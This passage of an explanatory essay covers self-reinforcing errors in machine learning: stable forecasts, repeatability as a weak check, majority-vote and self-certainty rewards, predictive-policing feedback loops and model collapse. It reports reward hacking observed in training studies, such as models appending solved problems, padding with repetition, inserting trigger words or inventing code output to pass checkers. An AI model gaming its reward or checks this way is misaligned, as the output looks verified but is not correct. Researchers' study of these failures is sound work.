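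The bank would be wrong to conclude from its records that these borrowers have a 60% chance of default whatever it does, because the chance would have been 30% with a forecast of 0. But as long as it keeps forecasting 0.6, its records will contain no evidence against that conclusion.

When forecasts have little influence on outcomes, the stable forecast is close to the optimal one. If the chance of default were 0.3 + 0.05 × forecast, the stable forecast would be about 0.316 and the optimal one about 0.306. Perdomo and colleagues prove this more generally for losses that curve upwards strongly enough and outcomes that change gradually with the model. They also prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the influence is weak enough.

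### Why aim for stability at all?

Without stability, developers can end up retraining forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an extreme example from earlier work, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, so a developer who retrains only on the latest outcome will forecast 0, then 1, then 0 again, without end. Outcomes also change suddenly at a cut-off in practice, for example when a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below it.

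Farina and Perdomo show that developers can always get stability if they accept a random mixture of models instead of a single one. Developers use a *no-regret* learning method, whose average loss over many rounds ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. A random choice among the models from all the rounds is then approximately stable, however people react to the forecasts. In the extreme case, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one brings the forecasts close to one half, which is also optimal.

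This is a good argument that stability protects against runaway retraining, and it may explain why common training methods often avoid such loops, but it doesn't show that stable models are correct. The guarantee is based on comparing models on the data that the mixture produced, so it doesn't cover what would have happened under a different forecast. Farina and Perdomo point out that, in the worst cases, a stable solution has the highest possible loss once its effect on outcomes is included.

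### The same answer on every run

Checking an AI's answer by asking again, as people often do, can mislead. For example, in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) put ten versions of the question "What is the largest planet?" to a very small language model. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no answer appeared more than twice. A compressed version of the model was more consistent, but it answered "the sun" six times.

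Larger models can give the same wrong answer every time. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of statistics on gene activity and asked for the top 20 genes among those of borderline significance. Each model returned the same list in all ten of its runs. The reference list came from DESeq2, a standard statistical program, and Riasat measured agreement as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. Gemini 3 scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 (about five shared genes if both lists have 20), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. In each run of another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names that were not in the table. The study used only one dataset, and its reference is the result of a procedure, not a biological fact. But the models' task was to follow that procedure, and because all three were equally repeatable, repeatability could not show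 which of them had done so.

Repeatability also depends on keeping the prompt fixed. Gemini's lists had an agreement of only 0.08 between two similar prompts, one emphasising statistical significance and the other effect size. The prompts asked for slightly different things, so some change was reasonable. Still, running either prompt ten times would not have shown how much the answer depended on the wording.

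The pattern extends to agents that carry out long tasks. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed. On almost every task, each model either succeeded on all five runs or failed on all five. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing, or to write a failing test first, hardly changed its overall success rate.

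Mehta argues that the agent misreads a task the same way each time. The evidence is that GPT-5's failed patches for one task shared far more code than patches for different tasks (0.36 against 0.05 on one measure). But patches for the same bug usually edit the same part of a program, so they would resemble each other even if the mistakes differed.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had an agent based on Llama 3.1 answer 94 questions by searching for evidence, with ten runs per question. It got 62 questions right on at least eight runs and 21 wrong on at least eight, mostly repeating the same wrong answer. The count of 21 is probably too high, because answers seem to have been marked wrong unless they strictly matched the answer key. In a later comparison that accepted looser matches, the same model was consistently right on 89 of 100 questions.

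That comparison also showed that developers can make an agent steadier without making it more accurate. An instruction to commit to one strategy reduced variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the neutral text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement between runs is strong evidence that an answer is correct if the runs' errors are independent. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and each run has a 70% chance of being right, whatever the question. Five runs will all be right 16.8% of the time and all wrong 0.2% of the time, so a unanimous answer is almost 99% likely to be correct. If the model instead gets the same 70% of questions right on every run and the same 30% wrong, its five runs will agree on every question, but the answer is still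 only 70% likely to be correct. Mehta's coding agents were much closer to the second case.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's preferred answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

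Methods that look for disagreement between samples cannot catch self-consistent errors, in which the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Tan and colleagues measured how often a method gave a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. The best-known method of this kind scored 82–92% on inconsistent errors but only 36–54% on self-consistent ones. A detector trained on the model's internal activity scored 75–86% on self-consistent errors, and adding the internal activity of a different model raised this to 81–93%.

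A different model helps because it tends to make different mistakes. When one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But some tasks seem to mislead models in general. Mehta's figures imply that on 17 of the 19 tasks where all five of GPT-5's patches failed, all five of Llama 4's failed too. Llama 4 failed in this way on 33 of the 50 tasks, so chance alone would give an overlap of 12 or 13.

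### Agreement before the reasoning has finished

A model may repeat an answer that it later changes. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) examines a way to save computing time in which a program interrupts a model's reasoning at regular intervals, asks for its current answer, and stops once several answers in a row agree. On one set of mathematics problems, the first answer given three times in a row was correct only 50.5% of the time. When the same reasoning ran to the end, the final answer was correct 90.7% of the time. In one case, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

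Early answers depended heavily on how the program asked for them. In the first tenth of the reasoning, two wordings of the request produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Two people examined 134 cases in which the repeated answer was wrong. They judged that the model had settled on a wrong value in 24.6% of them, that it had not yet reached a conclusion in 56.7%, and that the format of the request had produced the answer in 18.7%. These cases come from one model and a short limit on reasoning, conditions in which unfinished answers are especially common.

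Requiring more agreement reduced premature stops but removed most of the saving. With 12 matching answers in a row, the method saved 32% of the computation, but 10.6% of its stops were still on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 premature stops, 155 replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one, and only 16 did the opposite. With 30 matching answers, 7.2% of stops were still premature and the saving was only 8%. Another rule, which stopped the model when it was confident in a trial answer at a natural pause in its reasoning, saved 28% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Unlike a model that has settled on a wrong answer, these models could often correct themselves without new evidence if allowed to finish reasoning.

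## What happens when a model's own confidence or agreement is its reward?

Repeated agreement is a weak check on a model's answers, but developers also use it to train models, mainly because it takes little human work. A verifiable reward needs an answer key, test suite or other check for every training problem. People have to write most of these checks, and nobody can write them for problems that no expert can solve. A model's own answers are available for any question. If the model tends to be right when it is confident or when its answers agree, rewarding confidence or agreement should train it towards right answers without labels.

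### How the rewards work

The simplest self-generated reward is a vote. The model answers a question N times, and each answer earns

reward = 1 if it matches the most common of the N answers, 0 if it doesn't

Researchers call this a majority vote, although the most common answer wins even with fewer than half the votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the vote will help as long as it is more accurate than a single answer. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) applies the same reward to test questions, without their answers, so that the model adapts to the problems it has to solve.

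Other rewards measure confidence. At each step of a response, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Entropy* is high when the model spreads this probability over many tokens and zero when it is certain of one. An entropy reward favours responses with low entropy. *Self-certainty* is the KL distance from an even spread to the model's spread, averaged over the tokens of the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, it is 0 if all four are equally likely and about 2.1 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

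In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its score on similar test problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with Intuitor, and to 63.6% when the reward was based on either the majority vote or the true answers. On programming problems, which were not in the training, the score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell to 8.5% with rewards based on the true answers.

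*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collected 16 comparisons of this kind from four papers. Training without labels produced between 55% and 111% of the improvement that training with true answers produced. Some of this improvement may have little to do with reasoning. A smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school-level word problems, but at first it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of what it learned was probably how to give an answer at all.

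### How the favourite answer takes over

He and colleagues show what a majority vote does to the answers to one problem if training continues. In the idealised case, each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same constant:

new odds = old odds × e^β

This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else. (He and colleagues attach β to the penalty, so their constant is e^(1/β) and their β is the inverse of this one.) Suppose the constant is e, about 2.7, and the most common answer is wrong:

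| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The majority answer's probability tends to 100%. The calculation does not depend on which answer is right, so if the right answer had started at 40%, it would have reached 93% in the same three rounds. He et al. call this *sharpening*, meaning that training makes the model surer of what it already preferred. They extend the argument to the confidence rewards.

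The proof assumes that the vote keeps choosing the same answer and that every training step makes that answer more likely. It also measures the KL penalty against the latest policy in each round. A penalty tied to the original policy would stop the example at 64%, but the penalties used in practice are usually too weak to have much effect. A typical coefficient of 0.005 corresponds to a β of about 200.

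### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on the majority vote among its own answers and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first, majority voting worked at least as well as the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. They tried five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the batch size and the KL penalty. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

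The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model learned to write overly brief answers, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities and each extra token lowers it. Models rewarded for low average entropy padded their responses with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and brings the average down. Models trained on self-certainty or the majority vote declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

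In a separate experiment, He and colleagues used an entropy reward to train the model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. He et al. suggest using the number of steps before collapse to choose between models without labels, although their definition of collapse itself requires labels, because it compares the votes with true answers.

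Self-certainty can also fail quickly as a reward. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero in a run with Llama-3.2-3B. One test problem required the proper divisors of 284, which are the smaller numbers that divide it exactly. An early version of an Intuitor-trained model listed all five. The final version had higher self-certainty but left out 142, even though it had just worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142.

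Zhao and colleagues had found that Intuitor failed when a frozen copy of the original model measured self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the policy learned to add an easy, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. Training stayed stable when the current policy measured its own self-certainty, and they concluded that this setup prevents that kind of cheating. Lu and colleagues also used the current policy's self-certainty, and their runs show that updating the scorer can remove one way of cheating without keeping confidence tied to correctness.

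Lu and colleagues use a simple constructed case to show how one reward can first help and then harm. A model has three possible answers:

- a wrong one that it gives 80% of the time with little confidence
- the right one, which it gives 19% of the time with more confidence
- another wrong one, which it gives 1% of the time with the most confidence

Training on confidence first shifts probability from the common wrong answer to the right one, whose probability peaks at about 52%. Then the rare answer with the highest confidence becomes dominant, and the right answer's probability declines towards zero. Average self-certainty rises throughout this decline.

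Training on less of the feedback does not solve the problem. When the researchers discarded 40% of responses at random, accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1%. Their own method, which did better, sorts the tokens of each response by certainty and compares responses at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the eligible alternatives, each on at least eight of the ten levels. Across 12 benchmarks, the final Qwen3-1.7B model trained this way averaged 45.3%, compared with 43.5% for the best version from Intuitor's run. But training lasted only 115 steps, so the method may have delayed a collapse rather than prevented one.

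### Why wrong votes can still teach a model

Some results are hard to explain as sharpening on each problem separately. That would make a model's single answers at most about as accurate as its original majority votes. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL run that passed this limit. Before training, the most common of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of a set of mathematics problems. After training, its single answers were right more often than that on average. Part of the explanation may be that most rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. If a model gives ten different wrong answers and the vote picks one, training wrongly rewards that answer but correctly withholds reward from the other nine.

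He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. In another run, scores on outside tests rose even though almost all the votes on the 32 training problems were wrong.

Wilson and colleagues explain such results by how training combines the problems in a batch. For each problem, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the reward fastest. It then adds up the gradients and uses the total to change the parameters, which all the problems share. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote has little effect on the answer to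 its own question. In the first batch of one run, the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of the 76 problems they examined where the vote was wrong.

Wilson and colleagues then compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers by measuring the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Even updates based on true answers differ in direction when they come from different problems, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. After correcting for this sampling noise, they estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013 for five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 inside every margin of error. A real cosine can't exceed 1, but a corrected estimate can. On average, wrong votes did not measurably turn the update away from the direction given by true answers.

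### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wrong votes do little harm in a large batch if their errors point in unrelated directions. The sum of 64 unrelated errors of equal size is about eight times as large as a single error, but if they all point in the same direction, the sum is 64 times as large. *Error coherence* is the average alignment between the errors on different problems. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they all point the same way.

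If errors and correct gradients are equally large on each problem, the formula that Wilson and colleagues derive becomes

misdirection² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1) × error coherence) ÷ (1 + (B − 1) × signal coherence)

Misdirection is the size of the sideways push from the errors compared with the correct update. B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong vote. Signal coherence is the average alignment of the correct gradients, which was about 0.022 in one of their measurements. With a quarter of the votes wrong, the formula gives these values:

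| Problems in the batch | Misdirection from unrelated errors | Misdirection from errors as coherent as the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The coherence of errors hardly matters in small batches. As batches grow, unrelated errors average out, but coherent ones still misdirect training, however much data is added. At the start of training, the majority vote's errors had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a completely random reward.

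To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues reversed a fixed share of correct rewards, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
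| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

As in the earlier robot experiment, random reversals only weaken the update, like a lower learning rate would. At 30%, reversals by the shared rule turn the update slightly against the correct direction.

The damage depends on the size of the shared error as well as its coherence. When Wilson and colleagues used an ordinary reward model instead of votes, its errors were even more coherent than those from the length rule, but the cosine was still 0.98. Intuitor's cosine was 0.90 on the same model and 0.54 on another, mostly because self-certainty varied with response length.

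### How both results can be true

The close match between votes and true answers holds for one update at a time, but over a whole run, training on true answers still worked better. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 problems after 20 training steps, scoring both single answers and the most common of 64 answers. Training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But it raised the accuracy of the most common answer by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from true answers. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting, as He and colleagues' sharpening result predicts.

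The errors also became slightly coherent from one step to the next. Over nine steps, their sum grew a little faster than a sum of unrelated errors would have. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 to collapse. A small shared error could grow over that many steps, though neither group measured coherence all the way to a collapse.

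*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for that growth. It starts from He and colleagues' finding that, with majority votes as the reward, 600 steps of training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, but training on 512 or more did. The theory of sharpening doesn't explain why more data should make things worse.

In Ding's model, each yes-or-no problem has its own parameter, and all the problems share another parameter that pushes every answer the same way. In a language model, the shared parameter could represent a preference for a particular number. While most problems still have no strongly preferred answer, a small accidental push towards "yes" produces a few more votes for "yes", and those votes strengthen the push. With three answers per vote, a problem adds to this growth until the probability of its more likely answer reaches about 79%, and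 then counteracts it.

Adding problems slows the learning specific to each one, because each supplies a smaller share of the training signal, but it doesn't slow the growth of the shared influence, which gets a signal from all of them. With a larger training set, the model therefore stays undecided on each problem for longer, and the shared influence has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them. Doubling the strength of the shared influence cuts that number to roughly a quarter.

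In a small neural network, Ding found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse and that restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least at that scale. The theory is less useful for forecasting. Predictions from the network's initial state ranked runs by risk but were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes such a collapse in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked for the mass of sucrose in a solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. All its sampled answers agreed, so each earned full reward. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned that a model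 could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Once a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, training can't easily correct it. The usual algorithm learns from differences between the rewards for answers to the same question, and when all the answers agree, they all get the same reward.

### Why shared misconceptions are the dangerous case

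Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where many mistakes are specific to one problem. A slip in a geometry proof has little in common with a misread word problem, so such errors tend to cancel out.

Suppose instead that a model often converts Fahrenheit to Celsius by multiplying by 5/9 without first subtracting 32. The faulty method wins the vote on most temperature questions. Each wrong vote rewards the same omission, so the gradients point in a similar direction, and a larger batch of temperature questions doesn't help. Common misconceptions about history or medicine could have the same effect if many questions depend on them, and so could a habit, learned from human raters, of agreeing with mistaken users.

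Rewarding the majority answer is most dangerous when the model makes the same mistake in most of its answers but not all. If it makes the mistake in every answer, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If it makes the mistake in 12 answers out of 16, training penalises the four right answers and may eventually eliminate them. If that happens, later training has no right answers to reinforce, even if it rewards answers for being correct.

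Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they did not train on such questions. They also warn against reusing the same problems, since each repetition adds the same error again. A small run by He and colleagues on 32 problems illustrates this. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on all 32, even though scores on other problems had risen.

Wilson and colleagues recommend using fresh, varied problems and taking votes from the current model. In one test, votes from the original, frozen model were nearly as accurate as the current model's, but produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. These precautions help keep errors unrelated, but they can't reduce a model's confidence in a claim it treats as true in every context.

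### Checks from outside the model

Correcting a shared misconception requires information that the model's own answers don't contain, though a small amount may help. *TRUER* (2026) trains a separate corrector on problems with known answers, giving extra weight to cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The corrector then adjusts the votes on new, unlabelled problems. In every configuration tested, this worked better than ordinary TTRL and narrowed the gap to training on true answers.

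He and colleagues see more promise in tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the formula for an integral can be difficult, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. Similarly, it can check a proof with a proof checker or test a program by running it. These checks don't become less reliable as the model becomes more confident, and they can reward a right answer that the model rarely gives.

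Their own experiment is only weak evidence for this. They trained models on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Having the model check its own solutions led to much higher accuracy than an entropy reward. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checking, then recovered. But the checker was still the model itself, although a short program could have checked the arithmetic independently. With the small base model, the method worked with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

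External checks also have errors, and the pattern of those errors matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic after adding faults to a perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers that used a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

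Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker passed near misses, by about step 50 almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and accuracy stopped improving. When it passed any response that contained the word "Certainly", the model put that word at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the output. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker could cause a total collapse even if it passed very few wrong answers at the start, so a low error rate before training does not show that a checker is safe.

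Real test suites have comparable gaps. If the tests for a set of sorting programs check that the output is in order but never include duplicate entries, a program that deletes duplicates will pass. Because every task in the set has the same omission, training can reinforce the fault across all of them. A proof checker leaves much less room for error, but it can only confirm that a proof establishes the given statement. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

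## Which recorded cases show errors reinforcing themselves?

An error reinforces itself if its effects make the same error larger or more likely later. This happens in majority-vote training when the model's most common answer is wrong, because each round of reward makes that answer more common. Other errors last for years without growing. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high will probably be off by the same amount next year, however often people act on its readings.

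Judging whether an error reinforced itself in a recorded case requires knowing how the system's output got back into the data or rewards it learned from, and what broke that loop or could have broken it. It also requires a measure of the truth that is independent of the loop. If a forecast sends more police to a district and recorded crime there rises, the records alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong or the district really has more crime.

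### Predictive policing in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Police patrol those places, record the crimes they find, and feed the new records into the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this loop in drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police records, they combined a national survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a predictive policing vendor, and found that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

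So far the algorithm had only copied a bias in its data. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. Over a simulated year, the algorithm's estimates increasingly showed crime concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

No police force had used these forecasts. PredPol also objected that it did not predict drug crime, and told Mic this was because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument applies to any records that patrols influence, and that the simulated loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. Lum is right, but the strength of the loop depends on how much patrols change the records. Extra patrols probably uncover far more drug possession than burglary, which victims usually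 report.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the extreme case, in which an incident enters the records only if an officer is there to find it. In its model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn represents the records, with a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

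Suppose visits to A and B are equally likely to find a crime. Patrols should then be split evenly, but nothing pushes the urn towards an even split. If 70% of the balls are red, A gets 70% of the visits and, on average, 70% of the new balls, so its share stays at 70%. Chance can move the share a long way early on, when each new ball is a large part of the total, but later the share settles. It is then stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because the records it produces give no reason to change it.

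The starting records determine how likely each final split is. A's final share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 100 of each, A's share ends up between about 44% and 56% nine times out of ten. With nine red balls and one black, A gets 90% of patrols on average, and B has a 1 in 512 chance of ending up with the majority, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

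If the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually receives nearly all the patrols. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B. In the urn model, B's share tends to 100%, because a visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, and those balls make further visits to B more likely.

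This result describes the very long run. If chance played no part and each district started with ten records, B would need nearly 800 years of daily visits to get two-thirds of the patrols. The process is much faster if the crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the first district's share of patrols moved towards 100%, although its share of the incidents was 57%.

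Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts, regardless of where the officer patrols. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

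The proposed correction discards some of the officer's discoveries. If district A gets 90% of the visits, the software keeps only 10% of the incidents found there, but 90% of those found in district B. With equal crime rates, each district then contributes the same number of new records on average. In simulations, the corrected urn approached the right split. The same filter worked on PredPol's algorithm without changing its inner workings, although the forecasts remained noisy.

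The correction works only if the officer sometimes visits both districts and finds crime at its true rate in each. If officers make arrests in A for behaviour they ignore in B, the filter will remove the effect of extra visits but keep the effect of stricter enforcement. Residents' reports can be biased too. In a simulation of Bogotá by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. The simulation did not model patrols, so this bias came directly from the reports, and no feedback loop could enlarge it.

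Semsar and colleagues also simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Conventional hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to choose where to patrol, produced a similar loop. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the loop doesn't always widen the expected disparity.

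### What happened when police used the software?

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) measured part of the feedback loop in a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Every day an algorithm and a human analyst each drew a map of 20 small target areas, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The ethnic breakdown of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Arrests and recorded crime inside the target areas were both about twice as high with the algorithm's maps, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

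The Markup (2021) points out that this research came from PredPol's founders. The trial's design also limits what it can show about feedback. Because the type of map changed from day to day, both the algorithm and the analysts could draw on records from all earlier patrols, so any slow distortion of those records could have affected both. The trial also did not test the drug-crime loop, because its forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which are mostly crimes that victims report.

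*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction where PredPol changed which crimes it based its forecasts on in November 2019. The software kept calculating target areas the old way but did not show them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols prevented about three serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 target areas. They also appeared to increase recorded traffic offences, and they widened the gap between black and white people in arrests for serious violence and traffic incidents.

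Patrols can therefore raise or lower the next forecast for a place. Preventing a burglary lowers it by leaving one fewer in the records, while uncovering traffic offences raises it if the software counts them. The evidence for runaway feedback so far comes from simulations. Jabri measured the effect of patrols on crime and arrests, but neither field study followed an error through repeated forecasts and compared it with an independent measure of crime.

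### Training on other models' text

Language models learn mostly from text on the web, and some of that text now comes from earlier models. The most widely cited study of this loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. They repeated this for nine generations. Real text that the models had not seen provided a separate standard of correctness.

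The first model had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means the model predicts the real text better. Later generations trained without any original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Part of the loss comes from sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early model collapse. In late collapse, the output varies very little and no longer resembles the original data.

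Perfect copying would not favour false claims over true ones. If 70% of the documents say that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and 30% say 1987, repeated sampling will eventually leave only one date, with a 30% chance that it is 1987. For two common claims, this takes roughly as many generations as there are documents in each dataset. Rare facts can disappear much sooner. Real models also make systematic mistakes when they learn and generate text, and each generation can add to them.

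Because chance plays such a large part, the average over many runs may not match any single run. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a related loop, in which an agent relies on a memory it writes itself. It reports that in one set of 220 runs, all but 3.6% ended at one of two extremes.

### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new text usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

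For simple linear models, a mathematical proof shows why keeping the old data limits the error. If synthetic data replace the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the error is 100 times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the new synthetic data make up a shrinking share of the total, and generation n adds at most 1/n² of the first generation's error. The total therefore stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. In one type of image model, the error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the generated faces kept the main variations but lost details such as glasses.

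Later researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in the literature. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group counted any increase as collapse, while another said the model had avoided collapse because its error did not keep growing. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios easy to avoid but take the loss of rare material seriously.

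*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That would be a serious loss, but a model that stops improving doesn't necessarily get worse with each generation. The proof is therefore compatible with findings that accumulating data across generations prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work that disputes those findings, arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data.

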